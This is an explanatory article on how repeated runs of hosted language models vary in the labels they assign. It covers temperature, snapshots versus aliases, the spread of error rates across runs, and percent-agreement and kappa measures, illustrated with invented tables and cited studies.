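# Run-to-run and week-to-week variation in hosted language models: error rates and agreement on labels

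## Hosted models, labels and repeated runs

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and builds a reply from those probabilities. A hosted model is a language model that runs on a provider's machines. People use it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. People often use hosted models for sorting. Social scientists use them to put survey answers into categories, and medical researchers use them to pick out the abstracts worth reading in full. Each text or question to sort is an item, and the category the model returns is its label.

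A hosted model may label the same item differently when it is sent again with the same instructions. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met one requirement, a minimum number of meters and measurements in a study. Five identical requests on one day returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two opposite replies cited different studies in the same document. Anyone who relies on such labels needs to know how often they are wrong and how much they depend on when the request was sent.

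### From a request to a label

Each request includes a prompt containing the instructions, the permitted categories and the item to label. The model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its reply one token at a time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) describes this process. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the reply so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply, and repeats the process. Each draw affects all the later ones, so two replies to the same prompt can diverge at a single word and end in different labels.

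Temperature is a setting that controls how random each draw is. The model first gives each token *i* a score *yᵢ*, and the temperature *T* enters when the software turns scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula:

probability of token *i* = e^(*yᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*yⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "keep" with a score of 2 and "exclude" with a score of 1. It writes "keep" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and over 99% at 0.2. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, where the software should take the token with the highest score. In theory the reply is then the same every time, but Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 and still got varying answers, probably because of how providers run the models.

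The model replies in text, so another program has to extract the label. Tschisgale and Wulff made this easy by having OpenAI's GPT-4o answer a physics question in JSON, a format with named fields. One field held the worked solution and another the chosen options, and the scoring program used only the options. In an example from Atil and colleagues, a program reading free prose must recognise that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" give the same label.

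The wording therefore changes much more often than the label. On one of their tasks, spotting a humorous edit of a band or film title, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but the ten texts were not identical for any question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found the same pattern in replies to users who dispute a model's answer. The wording varied over five repetitions, while the categories for those replies were 88.6% to 96.7% stable, depending on the model.

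Users can partly choose what counts as the label, and their choice affects how much variation they find. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, had GPT-4o screen abstracts for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one question. For each abstract, the model answered a list of true-or-false questions, such as whether the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers ran 50 abstracts ten times each at temperature 0. The decision to include or exclude an abstract never changed, but the recorded grounds for exclusion occasionally did, so the system showed variation only if the grounds count as the labels.

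### What the user can fix and what stays out of sight

To measure variation, a user has to hold the model identifier, the settings and the exact wording of the prompt constant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording and found substantial disagreement between the labels they produced.

Users can now change fewer settings. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists temperature among the parameters to remove from a request whenever reasoning is on. Users can still choose the reasoning effort, which runs from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

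Suzuki tried to set the temperature to 0 on fourteen deployments. A deployment is one model reached through one route, such as the maker's own API or a cloud platform like Amazon Bedrock. Eight deployments returned an error, and another four were Google models, which ignore the setting according to Google's documentation. That left two, both of them the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Setting the temperature to zero was standard advice for years, but users can no longer follow it on most of the newest models.

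A model identifier is either a snapshot, which the provider says is fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that `chat-latest` received a new underlying model in June 2026 and another in August. Google offers aliases that automatically switch to the latest stable Gemini model.

A model's name alone does not show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. A date used to mark a snapshot, so `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` was fixed and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation the dateless name is itself the snapshot, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives `gpt-6-astra` as the default snapshot of the model of that name. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) mistakenly lists `claude-sonnet-4-6` among identifiers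 that "can point to updated model versions", which Anthropic calls a "common misconception" about that name.

As a precaution, the study published the access date of every batch of requests, which is good practice even with a true snapshot. A snapshot fixes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model. Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change while the model identifier stays the same, occasionally with small visible effects. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said that the weights were unchanged.

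Users cannot inspect any of this. They also cannot see which hardware handled a request, whether the provider put hidden instructions before their prompt, or which other customers' requests the same machine was processing at the time. Even those other requests can affect the answer.

### Items in rows, runs in columns

A run is one complete pass over the same items with the same prompt and settings. The results of several runs fit in a table with a row for each item, a column for each run and a label in each cell. Where people have already decided the right answers, their decisions go in a further column of reference labels. Here is an invented case in which a model sorts eight abstracts for a systematic review of drug trials:

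| Abstract | Reference | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| B | keep | keep | exclude | keep |
| C | keep | exclude | keep | exclude |
| D | exclude | keep | exclude | exclude |
| E | exclude | exclude | keep | keep |
| F | exclude | exclude | exclude | exclude |
| G | exclude | exclude | exclude | exclude |
| H | exclude | exclude | exclude | exclude |

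Comparing each run's column with the reference column gives the error rate, which is 25% for every run because each mislabels two of the eight abstracts. Comparing the labels along each row shows whether the runs agree with one another. Only A, F, G and H receive the same label in all three runs, so half the abstracts changed label at least once even though the error rate stayed the same.

Reading along the rows does not use the reference column, so it works just as well on items that nobody has labelled. This is the usual situation, since people use a model to avoid labelling everything by hand.

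*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) covers 428 issues, with three runs for each combination of model and prompt. From the same runs, it reports both the share of issues that received the same label all three times and the mean, range and standard deviation of the accuracy scores. The standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their mean. Error rates of 10%, 12% and 14% have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the three runs in the invented table have a standard deviation of zero.

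Correctness and consistency between runs are easy to confuse. Homiar and colleagues defined the consistency of their screening as the share of repetitions in which the model agreed with the human screeners, which is a measure of correctness. An abstract that the model wrongly excluded in all ten runs would score zero for consistency, even though it received the same label every time.

The team behind the invented review could easily miss the difference between runs. Each run keeps three abstracts, so the reading load is the same, and the error rate against the reference labels is also the same. However, run 2 excludes the trial in abstract B, while the other two runs exclude the trial in abstract C. If the team relies on the model's exclusions, nobody will read the excluded trial. Doctors and patients who later consult the review will get a conclusion that omits a relevant trial, and the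 run the team used determines which one. The changes to D and E do less harm, because a wrongly kept abstract only adds a little reading time.

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, consider missing an eligible study a greater threat to a review than keeping an ineligible one, so they accept extra reading to avoid it. In three runs over full articles on preventing osteoporotic fractures, Google's hosted Gemini 2.0 Flash kept between 78 and 82 articles per run. Its success rates correspond to finding between 39 and 41 of the 44 eligible studies, so at least two eligible studies that one run kept were missing from another. They call this variability minimal, and it is small as a percentage, but losing two eligible studies might still matter to a review team. Two other models, which they ran on their own workstation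 with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws), gave identical labels in all three runs.

### Minutes, hours and weeks apart

The columns of the table are dated, and the gaps between the dates determine what a comparison can show. A session is a group of runs made close together in time. Runs made back to back show the ordinary run-to-run variation that occurs while the system is, as far as anyone knows, unchanged. When runs are some hours apart, the load on the provider's machines may differ. Over weeks, the provider may have changed the software or pointed an alias to a different model version, which may have changed the probabilities behind the labels. Such a change in the probabilities is called drift.

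Tschisgale and Wulff designed their study to separate run-to-run variation from change over time. They sent GPT-4o the same question ten times every three hours from early August to the end of October 2025. The ten replies in each time slot show how much replies vary at that moment, and comparing slots can show whether the average has changed. Averaging over many replies gives a better estimate only if they all come from the same probability distribution. If the distribution changes halfway through, the average won't accurately describe either period.

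*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) had three models each annotate ancient myths ten times in one session, and had a human expert do the same work three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The study rightly treats the results as two different kinds of reliability, because ten repetitions in one session don't show whether a model would annotate the same way a month later.

Gaps between sessions can also confound experiments that aren't about variation over time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* tested GPT-5.4 mini with the basic prompt in late May 2026 and with the reworded prompts in early August. A difference between the two batches could come from the rewording or from the ten weeks in between. In October the researchers reran prompts and compared the new results with the original ones, an appropriate check for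 this problem.

### Steady labels and correct labels

High agreement between runs is not evidence that the labels are right. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to select genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated requests typically produced identical lists, but some of those lists shared no genes with the list from DESeq2, a statistics package for gene data. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer comments, warns that "repeatability can preserve a systematic error". In the invented table, a model that excluded abstract C in every run would look steadier than the one shown, but repeating the runs would not recover that trial.

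Disagreement between runs is more informative. If an item has one right label and two runs give it different labels, at least one run is wrong, and this is clear even without a reference label. Some items, though, have no label that everyone would accept. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 100 texts from each of 14 studies through seven open models ten times at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 40.6% of the texts that human coders disagreed on and 11.2% of the texts they agreed on. Qwen2.5-14B changed its labels much less often, at 6.0% and 1.0%, but it too changed them more often on the disputed texts. The reference label for such texts was also a close call, so some of what the table counts as error is a difference of opinion.

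## Minimum, mean and maximum error rates across runs

A run's error rate is the share of items whose label differs from the reference label. We summarise the error rates of several runs by their minimum, mean and maximum. The comparison between runs is fair even if the reference labels are disputed, as long as every run is scored against the same ones. Many studies report accuracy instead, which is one minus the error rate, so their lowest accuracy corresponds to the maximum error rate.

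If a model sorts the same 1,000 items into two categories five times and makes 112, 118, 120, 123 and 127 errors, its minimum error rate is 11.2%, its mean 12.0% and its maximum 12.7%. The runs differ from the mean of 120 errors by −8, −2, 0, 3 and 7, and the squares of these differences add up to 126. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of runs, gives a variance of 31.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 5.6 errors or 0.56 percentage points. Some programs divide by five instead, which gives 0.50 percentage points, so a study with this few runs should state which divisor it used.

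The minimum and maximum error rates describe only the completed runs, and a later run can fall outside them. If nothing changes between runs, each of six runs is as likely as any other to have the lowest or the highest error rate. A sixth run therefore has about a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

### The spread that chance alone produces

Call *pᵢ* the probability that the model mislabels item *i* in any one run. The item adds one error with probability *pᵢ* and none otherwise, and the variance of such a count is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). If the errors are independent, the variances of all *n* items add up. Turning the number of errors into a rate means dividing by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

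variance of a run's error rate = (1/*n*²) × Σᵢ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

Items that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the sum, while an item with an even chance of being mislabelled adds the most, 0.25. One would expect the spread in the example if the model always mislabelled 57 items, had an even chance of mislabelling each of another 126, and always labelled the other 817 correctly. It would then average 57 + 63 = 120 errors per run, with a standard deviation of √(126 × 0.25) = 5.6.

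Other probabilities with the same mean can give a very different spread. If every item had a 12% chance of error, the sum would be 105.6 and the standard deviation 1.03 points, the largest that independent errors with a 12% mean can produce. The error rate varies less when most errors fall on items the model nearly always gets wrong. Many labels can change even when the error rate is steady, as happened with the eight abstracts.

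The formula assumes no drift between runs and no correlation between errors on different items. If a provider changed its software between two runs and many items became harder at once, the error rates would vary more than the formula predicts.

### The same items again, or new ones

For 1,000 items and an error rate of 12%, the standard error from sampling items is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or 1.03 percentage points, nearly twice the standard deviation between runs.

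The 0.56 points measure how much the error rate typically moves when the same 1,000 items go through the model again, and the 1.03 points measure how far that rate may be from the rate on all the items they represent. The first figure is relevant to a team that only needs labels for these items. A team testing the model before giving it another 100,000 items needs the second, which repeating the test on the same items will not reduce much.

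Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out how much repetition can help. In their formula, *W* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), *B* is the variance of the *pᵢ* between items, and *R* is the number of runs:

variance of the mean error rate = (1/*n*) × (*B* + *W*/*R*)

Adding runs reduces only the term containing *W*. In the five-run example, *W* is 0.0315 and *B* is 0.0741. The standard error for new items is 1.03 points after one run and 0.90 after five, and it approaches 0.86 as more runs are added. If the estimate is only for the same 1,000 items, *B* drops out and the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.25 points.

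Zhou and colleagues measured both parts on 99 programming problems from LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and used LeetCode's own judge to check whether each program worked. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Repetition had little variation to average out because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The figures would differ at a higher temperature or on a set with more problems of moderate difficulty.

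Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all 495 results (99 problems times five runs) as if they were separate problems gives the wrong interval. For GPT-4.1, which failed 40.4% of the time, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct interval was 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the same 99. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three runs to estimate *W* and *B*, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. They warn that stored answers or changes on the provider's side would break the assumption that runs are independent. They could not check this assumption because they did not know the order in which the providers had processed their requests.

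Run-to-run variation makes up about 30% of the variance of a single label in the five-run example, and 26% for the median model in the programming study. The share was larger for some models in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), which had AI agents decide whether simulated financial data showed that returns were predictable. In an exploratory analysis, rerunning an agent on identical data accounted for 26% of the variance of a decision for the model Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 20 samples per condition.

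*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested models on repairing 500 software issues, with four repetitions. The number of issues limited precision more than variation between runs did. The standard deviation across repetitions was at most 1.3 points, while the 95% margin from the limited number of issues was ±1.7 to ±4.4 points, equivalent to a standard error of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 points.

### Ranges from different numbers of runs

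The range, the maximum minus the minimum, can only stay the same or grow as runs are added. If error rates follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the range to expect is a known multiple of the standard deviation:

| Number of runs | Expected range in standard deviations | Expected range in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.63 points |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.95 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.31 points |
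| 10 | 3.08 | 1.73 points |

The actual range in the example is 1.5 points, slightly more than expected for five runs. A range of 0.9 points from three runs indicates about the same variation as a range of 1.7 points from ten, because the expected range grows with the number of runs. Studies with different numbers of runs can be compared by dividing each range by the multiple for its number of runs, or by using the standard deviations.

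The standard deviation does not grow systematically with the number of runs, but an estimate from only a few runs is poor. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the estimate's precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs. That study used 50 runs to measure variation in token probabilities, and also reported the range. With the five runs of the example, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation starts at about 0.34 points and extends past the 1.03 points that independent errors allow. Five runs are enough to show that the variation is modest, but hardly enough to show that one model varies more than another.

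Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, propose reporting a prediction interval, which states where future results will probably fall. For *R* past runs with standard deviation *s*, the interval for the mean of *R′* future runs is:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1/*R* + 1/*R′*)

The multiplier *t* accounts for estimating *s* from few runs, and is 2.78 for a 95% interval with five runs. In the example, a single further run should fall within 12.0% ± 1.7 points, and the mean of five further runs within 12.0% ± 1.0 points. The interval for a single run is much wider than the range between the observed minimum and maximum, which is reasonable because a sixth run can easily fall outside that range.

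Blackwell and colleagues tested six models on questions about compass directions, repeating each test up to 30 times. They aimed for a prediction interval less than one point wide in total, for as many new runs as they had already made. On a set of 5,760 questions, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo met this target within four runs at default settings. A set of 100 simpler questions needed more runs, as the variance formula would suggest. With the standard deviation from the five-run example, meeting the same target would take 13 runs.

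Temperature 0 and a fixed seed usually reduced the number of runs needed, but they could also change the mean error rate. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from about 45% to 41% on the large set. The API used to reach the model may also affect the error rate. On the small set, the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mean error rate of 16.7% through Microsoft's Azure and 16.0% through OpenAI's own API, over 90 runs. The difference was statistically significant, so a prediction interval from one deployment may not hold for another.

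### Error rates in repeated runs

Repeated runs through an API gave slightly different error rates as early as 2022. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models understand implied answers, such as "I have to work" in reply to a party invitation. They repeated the 600-item test ten times on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and on a model from Cohere, with six wordings of the prompt. For each item they compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", so random sampling of tokens did not cause the differences.

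The standard deviations were 0.12 to 0.35 percentage points for the OpenAI model and 0.05 to 0.10 for Cohere's. With the wording whose results varied most between runs, the OpenAI model's error rate had a minimum of 30.5%, a mean of 31.2% and a maximum of 31.8%, a difference of eight items between the best and worst runs. The choice of wording affected the error rate far more, with means ranging from 26.3% to 32.6%.

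Newer models that write out an answer also have fairly steady error rates on exam questions. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software teams. They ran each model five times with each of three prompts, at default settings. Standard deviations were between 0.10 and 0.58 points, and ranges were between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

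Of all the conditions, Gemini with the plain prompt varied least, with its best and worst runs about two questions apart. GPT-5 mini with the prompt that told it to justify its answer from the official Scrum Guide varied most. Its mean error rate was 7.6%, and its best and worst runs were about 16 questions apart. The ranges in these two conditions were 2.0 and 2.7 standard deviations, compared with an expected 2.33 for five runs. The ranking of the three models did not change between runs.

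In longer tasks, more parts of the system can vary. *MemCode* (2026) tested a memory system for AI agents on 1,540 questions, using GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 and an automatic judge to score the answers. Over six runs, the error rate ranged from 21.3% to 22.1%, a difference of 13 questions. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna play particular users in surveys, chats, websites and apps, with three runs each on 502 to 707 tasks per setting. The standard deviation reached 2.0 points, and two runs of the same model differed by as much as 4.7 points. Some of that variation came from the judge and the simulated chat partner rather than the models under test.

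Runs spread over months have also produced steady error rates. In late 2023, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, put 335 multiple-choice questions on radiation and cancer biology to three models through their web pages, five times over three months. Their counts give these error rates:

| Model | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
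| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.9% | 39.0% | 40.0% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-2 | 46.3% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 1.0 points |

The ranges are 1.5 to 2.7 points, and ordinary run-to-run variation could account for them on a set this small. The study had no groups of runs made close together, so there is no way to separate that variation from drift. Suzuki made runs both within a day and on different days, but measured only whether the assessments matched, not whether they were right, so there are no error rates to compare.

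### Unreadable answers and the mix of true labels

An error rate also depends on how researchers treat replies that contain no usable label. Suppose the scoring program could not read ten of the correct labels in the best run of the example. Counting them as errors would raise that run's total from 112 errors to 122 and move it from first place to the middle of the five runs. Leaving them out would give 112 errors in 990 items, or 11.3%.

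Some studies count unusable answers or failed runs as errors, and others leave them out. Bertschmann and colleagues counted refusals and answers such as "insufficient information" as wrong, and *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* did the same with missing or unreadable labels when it tested its multi-step system. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days and found fairly stable averages among the runs that succeeded. Those averages left out five runs that failed on the Monday and four that failed on the Wednesday. The researchers considered this a normal fluctuation, but a user who needs a result every time would count those failures.

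The share of unreadable answers depends on the model and its settings. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asked models for probability estimates in a fixed format, 17,920 times per setting. OpenAI's o3-mini never broke the format, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 broke it at most 0.04% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini broke it 0.9% to 1.8% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. A change of that size in the share of unreadable answers could move an error rate by more than the 0.56 points between ordinary runs, so studies should count unreadable answers separately.

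When runs use different items, their error rates can differ because the mix of true labels differs. In the issue-classification study, the models mislabelled 50.6% of the bugs whose cause lay outside the project, 12.2% of the bugs from the project's own code, and 17.3% of the reports that were not bugs. The test set contained these in the proportions 1:1:2, which gave an overall error rate of 24.3%. Outside causes are less common in practice, and they made up 9% to 21% of bugs in earlier research on two software projects. If they made up 15% of the bugs and half of all reports were still not bugs, the same models would have an error rate of about 17.6%.

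Repeated runs on the same items keep the mix of true labels constant, unless the researchers drop unreadable answers and these are more common for one true label than another. New items in a later session can change the mix without anyone noticing. Reporting a separate error rate for each true label guards against this, but that is impossible when every item has the same true label, as in a well-known 2023 test of GPT-4 that contained only prime numbers. The error rate then shows only how often the model fails to give that label, and a model that gave it for every item would score perfectly.

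## Percent agreement on predicted labels

Researchers count agreement along the rows of the table in several ways, which can give quite different percentages for the same runs.

### Pairs of runs, all runs and the most frequent label

Suppose *R* runs label *n* items, and *cᵢₖ* is the number of runs that give item *i* the label *k*. Pairwise agreement is the share of items that receive the same label in two runs, averaged over every pair of runs:

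pairwise agreement = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σₖ *cᵢₖ*(*cᵢₖ* − 1) / (*R*(*R* − 1))

All-run agreement is the share of items that receive the same label in every run:

all-run agreement = (number of items with some *cᵢₖ* = *R*) / *n*

Agreement with the most frequent label is the share of runs that gave an item its commonest label, averaged over the items:

agreement with the most frequent label = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxₖ(*cᵢₖ*) / *R*

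For example, suppose three runs each label the same ten items. Eight items get the same label every time, and the runs split two to one on the other two. All-run agreement is 8/10, or 80%. The three runs form three pairs. All three pairs match on a unanimous item and one matches on a split item, so pairwise agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3)/10, or 86.7%. Two of the three runs give the most frequent label on a split item, so agreement with that label is (8 + 2 × 2/3)/10, or 93.3%. For the eight abstracts in the earlier table, the same three figures are 50%, 66.7% and 83.3%.

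Pairwise agreement estimates how many labels would change in a second run. At 86.7% agreement, the disagreement rate *D* is 13.3%, so about 1,330 of 10,000 labels would change. All-run agreement shows what share of items a person would have to check to review every disagreement between runs, here 20%. Agreement with the most frequent label shows how often a single run matched the label that a vote among the runs would choose.

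The way a study breaks a tied vote affects which label the item receives, but not the agreement figure. When all three runs gave different labels, *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* used the label from the run that reported the highest probability for its choice. Other studies pick one of the tied labels at random.

### More runs, lower all-run agreement

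Every added run is another chance for an item to change its label. If a model gives an item label *k* with probability *qₖ*, two runs match with probability Σₖ *qₖ*², while *R* runs all match with probability Σₖ *qₖ*^*R*. Suppose a model always gives 80% of the items the same label, and on the other 20% it chooses one label nine times in ten and another label the tenth time. These are the figures to expect:

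| Number of runs | Pairwise agreement | All-run agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 87.0% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 80.8% |

Every row uses the same model, so all-run figures from different numbers of runs are not comparable. Agreement with the most frequent label also depends somewhat on the number of runs. With two possible labels, it is at least 67% in three runs and 60% in five, even if the model labels an item at random.

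An item that gets the same label in every run may still be unstable. Suzuki calculates that five identical labels rule out, at the one-sided 95% level, only a chance greater than 45% that the label changes on any given run. An item that gets its usual label 55% of the time will get it in all five runs in about one in twenty sets of five runs.

Suzuki reports figures for both all-run and pairwise agreement. GPT-6 Luna, accessed through Microsoft's Azure, changed its label at least once in five runs on 18 of 70 requests, so all-run agreement was 74.3%. Two runs of the same request differed 13.7% of the time, so pairwise agreement was 86.3%. Among the 18 requests with changed labels, about 53% of pairs of runs differed. A four-to-one split would give 40% and a three-to-two split 60%, so on many of these requests more than one run departed from the most common label.

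Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 models predict whether each of 1,350 financial news articles would raise or lower the company's share price. Each model labelled every article five times at temperature 0. The abstract reports perfect agreement on 90–98% of the articles, but the detailed results include a few lower figures, down to 86.0% and 76.2% for two small DeepSeek models. The five hosted models ranged from 89.9% for Cohere's Command R+ to 97.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other nine ran on the researchers' own machine.

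The study also reports that GPT-4o gave the same label all five times on 92.3% of the articles, four times on 5.1% and three times on 2.5%. This works out at about 96.4% pairwise agreement and 97.9% agreement with the most frequent label. A rerun would therefore change about 3.6% of the labels, roughly half the 7.7% that a reader might infer from the 92.3% figure.

*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) had three open models sort 1,126 arguments into five categories, running each model three times at temperature 0.7. All three runs agreed on 81.1% to 89.1% of the arguments, depending on the model. These rates are lower than those for most models in the news study, even though that study used five runs, which give labels more chances to change. The higher temperature and the larger number of categories could both have contributed.

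### Identical text and identical answers

Atil and colleagues define two versions of all-run agreement, which they call total agreement rates. TARr@N is the percentage of items for which *N* runs return identical raw text. TARa@N is the percentage for which the answers extracted from those texts are the same, so TARa@10 is the all-run agreement on labels over ten runs.

The gap between them is the share of items whose wording changed while the label stayed the same. It can be as large as 100 points, and it was over 95 points for GPT-4o on the band and film titles described earlier. The gap doesn't affect someone who keeps only the label, but it matters if another program has to read the full reply or an auditor will rely on the reasons the model gave.

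The gap also depends on the format of the reply. A model limited to a single letter has almost no room to vary its wording, while one that explains its reasoning first can express the same answer in many ways. A low TARr@N may therefore reflect long replies more than unstable labels.

TARa@N depends on the program that extracts the answers, and Atil and colleagues warn that theirs has many hard-coded parts. Identical texts should yield identical answers, so TARa@N should never be lower than TARr@N. But in one of their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo has 97.2% agreement for raw text and 95.6% for answers, possibly because the program could not extract answers from some identical replies and counted them as disagreements.

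### Correcting for chance

Two runs that assigned labels at random would still agree on some items. Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement *Pₒ* with the agreement *Pₑ* expected from chance:

kappa = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two runs, and its *Pₑ* is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items given that label in one run times the share in the other. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of runs. Its *Pₒ* is the pairwise agreement, and its *Pₑ* is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share.

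Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can count a small difference between labels as less disagreement than a large difference. For plain categories with no missing labels, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa.

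These coefficients can be low even when nearly all the labels match. Suppose two runs label the same 100 abstracts "yes" or "no". Each run labels five abstracts "yes", but only two abstracts get a "yes" from both. The runs then disagree on six abstracts, three from each run, and agree on 94%. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each run had labeled half the abstracts "yes" and they still agreed on 94%, kappa would be 0.88.

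Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox and favour another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. For two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement, *Pₑ*, as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "yes". In the example, AC1 is 0.93. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which assumes that chance would use every label equally often, is 0.88. The same 200 labels therefore score 0.37, 0.88 or 0.93, depending on the coefficient.

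The low kappa points to a real problem. Most of the 94% agreement comes from abstracts that were easy to reject. Each run accepted five abstracts, but they agreed on only two of them, which should worry a review team looking for rare trials. Agreement on the rare "yes" label shows the problem more directly. It is twice the number of shared "yes" labels divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both runs, or 4/10. This 40% is easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.37, and it requires no assumption about chance.

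The assumption behind kappa also describes repeated runs poorly. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the criticism that Cohen's "always guess" model is unrealistic for human raters. It is no more realistic for a language model, whose label probabilities depend on the item. Two runs may both reject an abstract because it plainly describes the wrong kind of study, but kappa attributes much of that agreement to chance.

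Correcting for chance can reverse which of two questions has higher agreement. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran its classification pipeline ten times. Average inter-rater agreement was 91.6% on whether a data repository was available and 68.7% on whether data was cited, but Fleiss' kappa was lower for the repository question (0.36, compared with 0.49). Soares de Lima and colleagues also found the lowest alphas for legal and everyday arguments, where one category dominated and raw agreement was highest.

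Kappa also does not show which label the disagreements involve. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two people checked 1,170 decisions that a senior colleague had also made. The one with the higher kappa (0.71 against 0.63) accepted fewer of the decisions the senior colleague had endorsed (75% against 82%).

Kappa alone doesn't show how many labels changed between runs. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with three runs for each version of the task. Six of the models had an average Fleiss' kappa above 0.79. With two labels, a kappa of 0.79 means 98% agreement if the labels are split 5% to 95%, but 89.5% if they are split evenly. Between two runs, about 60 tweets would be expected to change labels in the first case and 315 in the second.

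The choice between percent agreement and kappa matters much less when labels are spread fairly evenly over several categories. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a language-model judge twice at temperature 0. On a question with four possible outcomes, agreement was 96.7% (kappa 0.95) and 93.3% (kappa 0.91).

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, argue that percent agreement is enough without Fleiss' kappa, because the two measures differed little in their tests and percent agreement is easier to interpret. They had 12 models judge 534 items, mostly replies from other models, with three prompts and five runs each at temperature 0. The lowest percent agreement for any model and prompt was 95.54%.

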